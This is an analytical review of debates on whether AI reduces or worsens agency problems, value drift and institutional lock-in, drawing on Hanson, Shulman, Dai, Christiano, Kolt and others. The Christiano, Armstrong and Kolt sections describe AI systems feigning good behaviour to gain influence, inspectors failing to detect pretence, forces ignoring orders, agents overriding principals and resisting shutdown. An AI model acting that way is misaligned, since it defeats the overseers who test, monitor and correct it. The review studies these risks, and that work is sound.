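Hanson thinks people underestimate rot when they expect a simple and powerful learning method to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself without limit, keep its values and rule forever. Each improvement would be another adaptation, and after enough of them the mind should become harder to improve. In his book *The Age of Em*, he guessed that even emulations of human brains would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that fresh scans of young people would have to replace them.

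This is a reason to doubt that such a mind would be easy to build, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible. Hanson's exception implies that someone who devoted enough resources to preventing rot might succeed, and he doesn't estimate how much that would take. He also points out that machine learning systems trained in one area usually find it harder to learn a very different one. Large language models are at least a partial counterexample, since developers train them on very broad collections of text and can then adapt them to many jobs with much less training.

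A rigid mind's values could still change. Useful changes can be hard to make in an old organisation even as its goals keep drifting, and Hanson expects the values of AI systems to keep changing, as human values do. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) applies this view to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises it, they argue that an AI's training is a poor guide to what it will want once it is much more powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us.

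Hanson objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed, including human ones. We cannot predict what they will want either, and they too may be far more powerful than we are. Some people told him that AI is different because it might change faster or because human desires are harder to reshape. He answers that culture also changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that the number of years matters, as opposed to how much the beings involved experience in that time.

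Someone could accept Hanson's comparison of AI to human descendants and still conclude that very powerful descendants of any kind would be dangerous if their values were different enough. Human descendants also inherit brains much like ours, which may limit how far culture can change their values, whereas developers can train AI systems towards a much wider range of goals. Hanson thinks this difference is smaller than his critics do, but the review does not measure it.

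Hanson also suspects that training tells us something about later behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares use the human taste for sucralose, an artificial sweetener, as an example of something nobody could have predicted from evolution. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, thought this taste was predictable because evolution gave people a rough detector for useful food, and sucralose triggers it. Erich Grunewald replied that the same approach would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries.

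Finally, Hanson objects to the idea that people can influence an AI only at the beginning. He thinks people might have a long period in which to watch how AI systems behave and reward the behaviour they want. They could then correct some changes in values as they appeared, provided they could still recognise bad behaviour and had the power to respond.

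## The view that copying and testing remove the problems

People would not need to correct an AI's values if those values never changed. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how someone might keep the values of emulations from changing.

Suppose a government wants a million honest tax inspectors. It scans one inspector it trusts and saves the emulation as a file. Testers run copies of the file through staged situations, such as the offer of a bribe, and observe both the copies' behaviour and the software itself. If the results are good, the government starts a million more copies, which all begin with the same loyalties. Experience would eventually change them in different ways, so the government deletes each copy after a short time and starts a fresh one.

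Testers could offer a saved mind a thousand slightly different bribes, restoring it before each one so that it remembered none of the others. Employers cannot do this with ordinary staff, because a person remembers the last test and may have changed by the next one.

The plan needs copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he thought some people's emulations would be willing to do so. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might think deletion is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

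Superorganisms would also be productive. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, then start a copy from that state for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. The operator could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep the best. In a competitive market, wages would fall to about the cost of running an emulation, so even a modest advantage would let superorganisms price out emulations that refused deletion.

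Copies that are deleted sooner, though, spend a larger share of their time preparing. A copy that takes an hour to read a case file spends an eighth of its time reading if it runs for eight hours, and half if it runs for two. Shulman proposes saving a new version once the copy has read the file and using that for the rest of the job. But the testers approved the old version, so they would have to test the new one too, or assume that reading the file had not changed its loyalties.

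Shulman did not think copying would stop drift by itself. Superorganisms in fierce competition might have to adopt any change that made them more productive, even one that risked altering their values. He thought they might escape this pressure by forming a single global power, perhaps through treaties that joint teams of copies would enforce. The same methods could protect a liberal constitution or keep a totalitarian government in power permanently.

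### Hanson's objections to superorganisms

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but "perhaps not by much". The Mars orbiter's engineers and navigators, for example, all wanted it to arrive safely. Hanson also thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree, before anyone started it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay its way. This would take much less devotion than a superorganism requires.

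He also questioned what he took to be Shulman's view that values are like a small file an engineer can install unchanged in every part of a large system. If values are closely connected to everything else a mind knows, a copy's values may change as it learns a new job. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

An operator who keeps copies from diverging by using a single template and deleting every copy soon after it starts loses much of what the copies learn. Hanson thought there might be no easy way to merge copies that had adapted to different jobs. The copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. If a specialist completes 100 cases a day and the template completes 70, the template is the better choice only if conflicts among specialists would waste more than 30 percent of their output.

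The operator could keep a separate template for each job. In a note he added to the post, Hanson accepts that workers with similar tasks would probably be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a bit better. In a tax agency, such copying might remove most of the conflict among clerks. But the clerks, managers and programmers would come from different originals and could still have different aims.

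Hanson points out that values tend to be more unified in a single brain than in a species, and in a team than in a nation, even though unity on a larger scale could bring huge gains in war. He infers that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. But neither evolution nor any government could ever copy a trained adult, so the past is a weaker guide to what copying could do. He also argues that evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably make them worse at something else. This concern applies less to AI systems that developers train from scratch.

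### One owner and a firm of any size

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Large firms have several advantages over small ones. For instance, they can spread fixed costs over more sales, and two monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other.

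Suppose one monopoly makes batteries for £20 each, and another puts one in every radio it sells and has no other costs. The number of radios people buy is 100 minus the price in pounds. As separate firms, the first does best by charging £60 for a battery and the second by charging £80 for a radio. They sell 20 radios and make £1,200 between them. If they merge and treat the battery as costing £20, their best price for a radio is £60. They then sell 40 and make £1,600, so the owners and the customers both gain.

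Dai argued that firms stop merging at some point because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the firm would lose almost nothing to office politics, audits or employees who hide what they know. Dai calls these losses coordination costs, but most are agency costs, because they arise from differences in aims. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. Some governments might therefore nationalise everything and put it under a single AGI to outcompete other countries.

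In Williamson's model of hierarchies, the firm that lost 10 percent of its leaders' intentions at each layer could grow to at most about 118,000 workers. If loyal AI workers halved that loss, the limit would rise to about 97 billion, so something other than loss of control would have to stop the firm from growing.

### Whether complexity would still limit firms

In the comments on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah called the argument quite compelling for human-level AGI that tries to do what a particular person wants. But he was not convinced that conflicts of interest were the main problem in large firms. When he worked at such firms, his aims did not clash with the company's. The difficulty was that the company's plan, if it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily. Loyal AI workers might face the same difficulty, because explaining the whole plan to all of them could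 take a great deal of effort.

Dai replied that a giant firm could run each division as if it were a separate company, as Hanson had described. The chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when coordination would help. However complex the firm became, it would then do at least as well as a group of independent companies. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner would learn less about which ones were doing well, though he guessed that this effect was small. Dai answered that the owner could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. Closing a division would be harder if each had become a monopoly, as Shah had imagined, because nothing could replace it.

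Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest matter most, partly because of a list of firms' inefficiencies that Dai had found on Hanson's blog. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had written that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Dai had asked Hanson what else hinders coordination, but Hanson had not answered.

Neither Dai nor Shah had measurements. The Italian purchasing data give some support to Shah's original doubt, since most of the waste did not seem to benefit officials. However, loyal AI workers would at least not overpay to save themselves trouble.

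The argument also depends on what kind of AI the firm uses. Shah pointed out that if developers trained a separate AI service for each task, the services could have conflicting aims, and Dai agreed. Dai thought copies of a single AGI could specialise and probably still keep their shared values, while emulations might not. Hanson's doubt about separating values from the rest of a mind applies here too, and Dai gave no detailed reason why AGI would be different.

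Even identical copies may be hard to manage as a group. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that when many agents work on one task, it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for the result. Developers who trained a single agent and then copied it might therefore lack good ways to give the whole group new goals. Competition between members could also make a group behave dangerously in ways that tests on a single copy might not reveal.

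### A company run by copies of its chief executive

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, imagines Google with an AI in every job. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies set the strategy for each product, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel argues that there would be no agency problem among the staff, because every decision would come from the same mind. He was 25 percent sure that his account roughly describes how such firms will work.

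Patel expects firms to copy successful teams as well as individuals. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answers that companies consist of people, so they cannot reproduce what made them successful and may not even be able to preserve it as they age. A company made of software could save a copy of itself at its best and start new branches from that copy. This would partly remedy rot, though the copy would be adapted to the market at the time it was saved.

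Patel also responds to Hanson's objection about templates. A central AI would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights, so the firm would not have to choose between one general template and many separate specialists. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, but he does not show that merging would work this well. In a footnote, he suggests that firms may prefer to limit what copies can send each other, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

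Merging also conflicts with Shulman's method, in which the operator deletes copies before experience can change them. Patel's central AI keeps changing in response to the experience of millions of copies. A bad habit that one copy picked up could spread to all the others, and the testers would have to examine a new mind after every merger.

Patel allows for one large agency problem. He thinks conflict among employees would disappear, but conflict between the company and its owners would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. Profits and losses would still provide some outside check on the company's plans.

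### Local knowledge and central control

Dai admitted that people had relied on mistaken theories about large organisations before, since many intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work because nobody can collect the needed knowledge in one place. Local people have much of it but may be unable to put it into words, and it soon goes out of date. A shopkeeper, for example, may know which customers will want something tomorrow but be unable to explain it to a planner.

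In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection. Unlike Dai, they do not assume that workers are loyal. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. How hard the manager tries depends partly on who owns the café, because a manager who owns it can run it alone if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so has more to gain from improving it. But a headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

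Let *V* be the value that a little more effort by one manager would add if the manager and headquarters worked together with just that café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this by λ. A manager who owned the café and worked alone would get only a fraction α of it. The parties divide their earnings by a standard bargaining rule, which gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager could achieve with headquarters and 1/2 to what the manager could achieve alone. The manager's reward for extra effort also includes a share of what all three produce together, but that share is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is

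λ*V*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and *V*/6 + α*V*/2 if the managers do.

Managers therefore try harder under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certainly better if this condition holds. If managers could achieve 20 percent of the value alone, coordination would have to raise it by more than 60 percent.

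This assumes that headquarters can use a café without the knowledge its manager has. In Hayek's case, that knowledge exists only in the manager's head, so headquarters gains nothing from owning the building, and local ownership is better in the model however useful coordination might be. But if AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can use, the condition above applies again.

Headquarters also has to process all this information. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

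λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α still at 20 percent, a headquarters that can handle 20 of them needs coordination to multiply the value about sixfold. If AI lets it handle all 100, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. This bears on Shah's worry about complexity, because an AI may be able to understand a plan that is too large for any employee to understand.

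Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of these changes in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. These examples show that firms with better information can take decisions away from local staff, but they involve older technology. Retailers may also have grown for other reasons, such as mergers and cheaper imports.

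Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge in the other direction. In a franchise, much of the expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual. A restaurant owner with an AI that could forecast demand and manage stock might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think central control will still prevail where the gains from coordination are large. Which effect is stronger may depend on how widely available the best AI is. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did.

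The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, the company says that central planning fails because people acquire productive knowledge through their work and hold it privately, not because planners lack intelligence. A central AI, it says, would have the same trouble collecting that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would reply that AI can increasingly extract such knowledge from records of what people do. But people have a reason to keep some of what they know to themselves if they expect a firm to need them less once it has recorded that knowledge. If AI systems did all the work, that reason might disappear.

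### How an institution could keep its goals

A perfectly obedient organisation could still drift if the goals of the AI at its centre changed. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, describes how an institution might prevent this.

Storing the goal is the easy part. Computers can keep several copies of a file and repair any that differ from the majority. If errors occur independently in each copy, the chance that they corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The institution could also keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster would destroy them all. It could store whole minds this way and later ask them what the founders' instructions mean in a situation nobody foresaw.

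But error correction only ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI can also change because it has correctly processed something new. Suppose an institution's goal is to preserve democracy. Its AI may study new forms of government for a century and come to understand "democracy" differently, without any computing error. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such drift might be very rare, but they don't rely on this.

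For routine jobs, the institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state. Resets would stop errors from accumulating, much as a founder's written rule does in a religious order.

Some jobs, such as research, take too long for frequent resets. The institution could have other copies supervise the researchers and approve each new design. The supervisors would spend much less time on the subject, so it would be less likely to change them. They might not understand every decision, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

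For an important decision in a new situation, the institution could start several copies of its original AI and brief each with the same evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies reached different conclusions, the result would depend on the briefing as well as the original values. The copies could then discuss the question and advise on how to brief further copies. If they still could not agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and keep its AI systems away from the argument that had caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology to avoid new questions.

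### What a majority vote can correct

The institution could also have several copies judge a question separately and follow the majority. Suppose each of three copies has a probability *p* of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1 percent, this comes to 0.0298 percent, or about one decision in 3,400. Five copies would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions.

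Copies of one model have the same weights, however, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If they share all of them, three copies are wrong exactly as often as one. Sharing even a tenth of them removes most of the benefit of adding more copies:

| Number of copies | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared by every copy | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
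| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1% |

In the middle column, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 percent, because all the copies make the same mistake on one question in a thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting only as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random. Giving the copies different briefings may expose some shared weaknesses, but if a flaw in the original AI led to the same wrong answer after every briefing, the panel would agree and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

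### What the lock-in argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology if it had to. They think there is at least a 20 percent chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims concern what would be possible rather than what people are likely to do.

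The argument assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability, and developers could use slow and expensive methods if the institution was powerful enough to ban competitors. If developers never solve the problem, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge. Resets and votes could preserve an AI's loyalty, but someone would first have to create it. Jensen and Meckling's shareholders face the same agency problem with a manager.

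The methods also prevent drift by entrenching the original design. Every judge, supervisor and test would depend on the saved minds, so a mistake in them could last as long as the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that locking in the wrong values could be catastrophic. They suggest that an institution could allow only the kinds of change its founders had approved, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. It would then have to distinguish real reflection from drift, which human organisations often find difficult. The three also warn that resetting and testing AI systems might do serious harm if those systems have interests.

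### Immortality and stable values

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill made the related argument that because AGI software need never die and its owners could copy it exactly, whoever controlled it might be able to fix their values in place indefinitely. Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can all outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it changes and rots. Hanson added that immortality does not lead to world domination either, since bacteria compete constantly even though people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal.

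Hanson also criticised MacAskill's remedy, which is to protect a variety of values and give humanity a long time to reflect before it settles on any. He argued that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations to allow this might itself freeze the world's values.

MacAskill has since listed AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings as separate ways early choices could have lasting effects, in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. He is not very confident that either will come about. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value.

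Hanson's examples are good evidence that a long life alone does not keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against *AGI and Lock-in*, because no city or firm has been able to restart its officials from a saved state. An institution run by software could do this, and if it could also stop the world from changing, it might avoid the repeated adaptation that makes software rot. Otherwise, it would have to let some of its AI systems learn, and would then depend on tests to detect changes in their goals.

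## The view that AI makes agency problems worse

Tests can keep AI systems loyal only if the testers can tell good work from work that merely looks good. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could become harder as AI improves. Christiano worries that people will hand over more and more work to systems that do well by every available measure, and will gradually lose control of the results. He thinks failure probably won't look like a single malicious system taking its makers by surprise. His story assumes that developers have failed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

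### Goals that are easy to measure

Organisations already favour goals they can measure, as the IRS did with its telephone target. Machine learning widens the gap between how well they pursue these goals and how well they pursue others, because it finds strategies by trial and error, which requires a score. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

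A larger search is also more likely to find a way to cheat. Suppose one in 1,000 ways to reduce reported crime works by discouraging victims from reporting it, and that this improves the figures more than any honest method. A police force that tries ten methods and keeps the best has a 1 percent chance of choosing a dishonest one. If it uses AI to try 10,000, the chance is more than 99.99 percent, even if nobody in the force wanted to cheat.

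At first, people would notice the worst abuses and improve the measure or add a rule. Christiano expects these repairs to become too complicated for people as well, so people would delegate them to systems that also learn from measurable results. Many people would be getting richer, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A country that slowed down to find out would fall behind its rivals.

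### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of the story, systems try to increase their control over money, institutions or weapons. Corrupt officials and companies obsessed with growth already behave this way. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, because people give successful systems more to do. People could not tell from its score alone whether it wanted influence or only wanted to do the job.

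Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals would give an AI a reason to do so, and few would match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers seriously tried to prevent it.

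These systems could be hard to remove. If a government gives more authority to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain authority. Inspectors can detect pretence only while they understand something that the system does not. If the inspectors are AI systems, their training may have made them seek influence too.

While people can still recover from a widespread failure of automation, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating. Once people can no longer recover, a war or cyberattack might set off a series of failures that leaves such systems in control. They could also take control without any visible disaster, if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. Christiano says that any story this precise is very unlikely to come true. He is concerned that training keeps introducing such systems and nobody can reliably find and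 remove them.

### Hanson's young ruler

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treats this view as a claim about agency costs and says he knows of nothing in the large economic literature to support it. When an activity doubles in value, he expects the losses from delegation to roughly double too, along with agency rents, the extra income agents can earn because nobody sees everything they know and do. If delegation costs a fifth of a job's value, the principal keeps £80 of a £100 job and £800 of a £1,000 job. A more capable agent who raised the value from £100 to £1,000 would leave the principal worse off only by wasting or keeping more than 92 percent of it.

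Hanson lists several things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence is not on the list. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet their models typically predict only modest losses from delegation. In the standard model of hidden effort, delegation even loses a smaller share of the possible surplus when the worker finds effort easier.

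Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, let alone that the most capable ministers possible would be the worst. He therefore puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is different.

However, his list does not clearly support either side. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than human employees, and their reasoning may be harder to inspect. But an AI agent is easier to replace than a skilled employee, and it is not necessarily risk-averse.

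Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, because nobody knew what powerful AI would be like. This argument was stronger in 2019, before researchers could test AI agents built on large language models. A comment under Hanson's post describes one early test, *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. The test shows that such conflicts can arise, but those models are now old, and a shopping task gives little indication of how large the losses could become.

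### What the economic models leave out

Christiano has since said that his story does not require unusually high agency rents. Ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems could save them and use them later. Suppose people own 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1 percent, and that human wealth grows by 2 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. After 61 years the AI systems own more than half, although people are more than three times as rich as at the start. Each act of delegation may have been a good bargain. Models of delegation cover how much an agent takes from a job, but not what it does with the money afterwards.

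AI systems might have no such savings, since their owners could collect everything they earn. Competition could also keep rents low, because it is easy to run another copy of an AI. In the hidden-effort model, the employer can set the fixed wage so low that the worker gains nothing by taking the job, yet some of the surplus is still lost. Delegation can therefore hurt a principal without making the agent any richer.

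The models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, but cannot see which of those things the agent did. An employer who knows that clerks may slack off can design their pay accordingly, but will not guard against forged accounts if he has never imagined that a clerk could forge them. Economists have built a few models of this kind of ignorance, but the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. If an agent has a harmful trick that the principal has never thought of, the principal may get hurt. These models don't establish whether a real AI would have such a trick.

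Very few principal-agent models make the agent smarter than the principal. The literature Hanson cites does include perfectly rational agents, but their principals are usually perfectly rational too, so these models are a poor guide to what happens when the agent is far smarter. The results also depend heavily on the details of the task. The literature therefore gives little support to Hanson's optimism about very capable agents, but it doesn't support Christiano's pessimism either.

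### When nobody can punish the agent

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents who expect strong courts and other institutions to punish them if they go too far, while a regent with an army has no such fear. If institutions could not punish a powerful AI, most of the literature Hanson cites would not apply to it.

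One commenter objected that a list of deposed children leaves out the children whose regents served them well. Comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult rulers would be more informative. If the rates were similar, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser might not matter much. Neither Armstrong nor the commenter gave figures.

Another commenter thought Hanson had answered a question about the average agent, when the danger might come from a single one. If each of 500 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying its principal in a given year, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will. How much this matters depends on whether the other agents and their principals could contain the damage.

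People might also stop using AI agents once they saw that agreements with them could not be enforced. That would be a safeguard if the first failures were small and easy to recognise, and if people could still manage without the agents. In Christiano's story, both conditions gradually stop being true.

### Pay, monitoring and punishment

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. The instruction does not specify which products the agent may sell, whom it may target or what it may tell them. A human agent would also have to interpret the instruction. Employers usually deal with this by giving human agents a share of the profits, monitoring them and punishing misconduct, but Kolt doubts that any of these will work as well with AI.

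Profit sharing works because people want money, and an AI might not. Developers could train an agent to value its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that profit sharing is supposed to reduce. Pay also wouldn't prevent mistakes caused by incompetence, such as an AI customer service agent misstating company policy in an unfamiliar case.

Monitoring AI agents is difficult because they may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to follow. If a company bought an agent because it does the job better than any employee, the employees may be unable to judge its work. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. People who trusted the monitors would also rely more on the original agents, so a failure would do more damage.

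Dismissing an AI agent as punishment is expensive for a business that depends on it, and some agents may resist being shut down. Fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom, and training it to value freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Penalizing developers looks more promising because they care about money and reputation and can change how they train their systems.

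Kolt also cites an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt on AI agents whose designers had specified the reward wrongly. The more capable agents often earned more of this reward but did worse at what it was supposed to represent. This is evidence that greater ability can hurt the principal, though a principal who noticed the problem could change the reward.

It may be impossible to get the reward completely right. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not say what to do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, but people can fill many of the gaps because they share norms about what is reasonable. A trained model may fill them in ways that nobody expects. For instance, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then advised a user with marital problems to consider hiring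 an assassin. Developers can therefore build a system that is very good at pursuing its goals without knowing exactly what those goals are.

The same chapter gives one of the better reasons to expect AI agents to be easier to manage than people. Most people dislike work, but developers might be able to choose rewards that leave an AI with no temptation to shirk, so nobody would need to monitor its effort. This would remove the problem in the hidden-effort model. It would not help with a job like the one Holmström and Milgrom's clerk has, because an AI that never shirks could still spend all its time on the tasks that count towards its reward and neglect the others.

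### Cheap work and expensive checking

Even a principal with a good contract needs to know whether the agent has kept to it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make work much cheaper without doing the same for checking. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task is

*c*_A = *H*/[*K*(*A* + *P*)],

where *H* measures how complex and uncertain the task is, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is private data. The cost of having a person check the result is

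*c*_H = *wt*/*S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost but leaves the second unchanged. The delay *t* is a fraction of a second for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company. Greater experience makes checking faster, but experienced people also charge more.

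Suppose a firm can get a safety report from an AI for £20 and have an expert check it for £60. If the AI's price falls to £2, the total falls only from £80 to £62, so the firm may be tempted to skip the check. If 5 percent of unchecked reports contain a mistake that causes £2,000 of damage, the average damage is £100 per report, so a check that catches these mistakes is worth £60. But if the firm pays for only half the damage, it loses an average of £50 per report and saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to face this choice and recommend liability rules that would make firms bear more of the risk.

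They define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do affordably minus the share people can check affordably. The gap can understate the danger. If AI can affordably do 40 percent of tasks and people can affordably check 40 percent, the gap is zero, but if the two sets of tasks don't overlap, nobody can affordably check any of the AI's work.

Fewer people may also be able to check AI's work. Experts usually learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI may take over that work first. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Experts who correct an AI's mistakes also produce data that developers can use to replace them. Possible remedies include tools that make an AI's behaviour easier to inspect, simulated practice for beginners, and systems that revert to cautious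 behaviour when oversight weakens.

This model is theoretical, and it makes checking scarce partly by definition. Once engineers automate a check, such as a test that a program must pass, it counts in the model as work that AI can do, so the only checking left is what people still have to judge. The practical importance of this scarcity depends on how much important work people still have to judge, which the model does not estimate. Using AI to judge that work would help less than it seems to if the worker and the checker had the same blind spots, as copies of an AI that vote together may.

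### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power and each one did what its operator asked. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. About 60 percent of US national output goes to pay for labour, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, where soldiers can refuse an order to attack a crowd.

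A government that cared only about its own revenue and took 30 percent of everyone's income in tax would still build schools if each £1 it spent on them raised citizens' later incomes by £5, because it would get £1.50 back. If AI did most of the work and the same £1 raised incomes by only £1, the government would get 30 pence back and have no financial reason to continue. The citizens are the principals and the government is their agent. Taxing their incomes had given it a stake in their prosperity, much as shares give a manager a stake in the company's.

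Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for its people's labour is not the only thing that keeps it accountable. The argument therefore holds only if voting and other deliberate controls also weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments could use AI to predict and prevent protest.

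Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the other, they can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A government could tax AI profits and share out the money, but people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge might lose out to those that did not. This would be value drift across a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

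### Delegation to AI and delegation between AIs

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two relationships as one. Dai was mainly concerned with how AI workers would deal with each other inside a firm, and assumed that they tried to do what the chief executive wanted. Christiano is mainly concerned with whether AI systems do what people want. AI could greatly reduce agency costs among AI workers while increasing them between people and AI systems.

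Patel's automated company in *What fully automated firms will look like* has no conflict among its staff but a worse one with its shareholders. Jensen and Meckling's investors could protect themselves by paying less for shares when they expected waste. But they would need to predict accurately what managers would do, which would be hard if they understood almost nothing about the company. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers persuade them that their money is achieving what they wanted when it is not.

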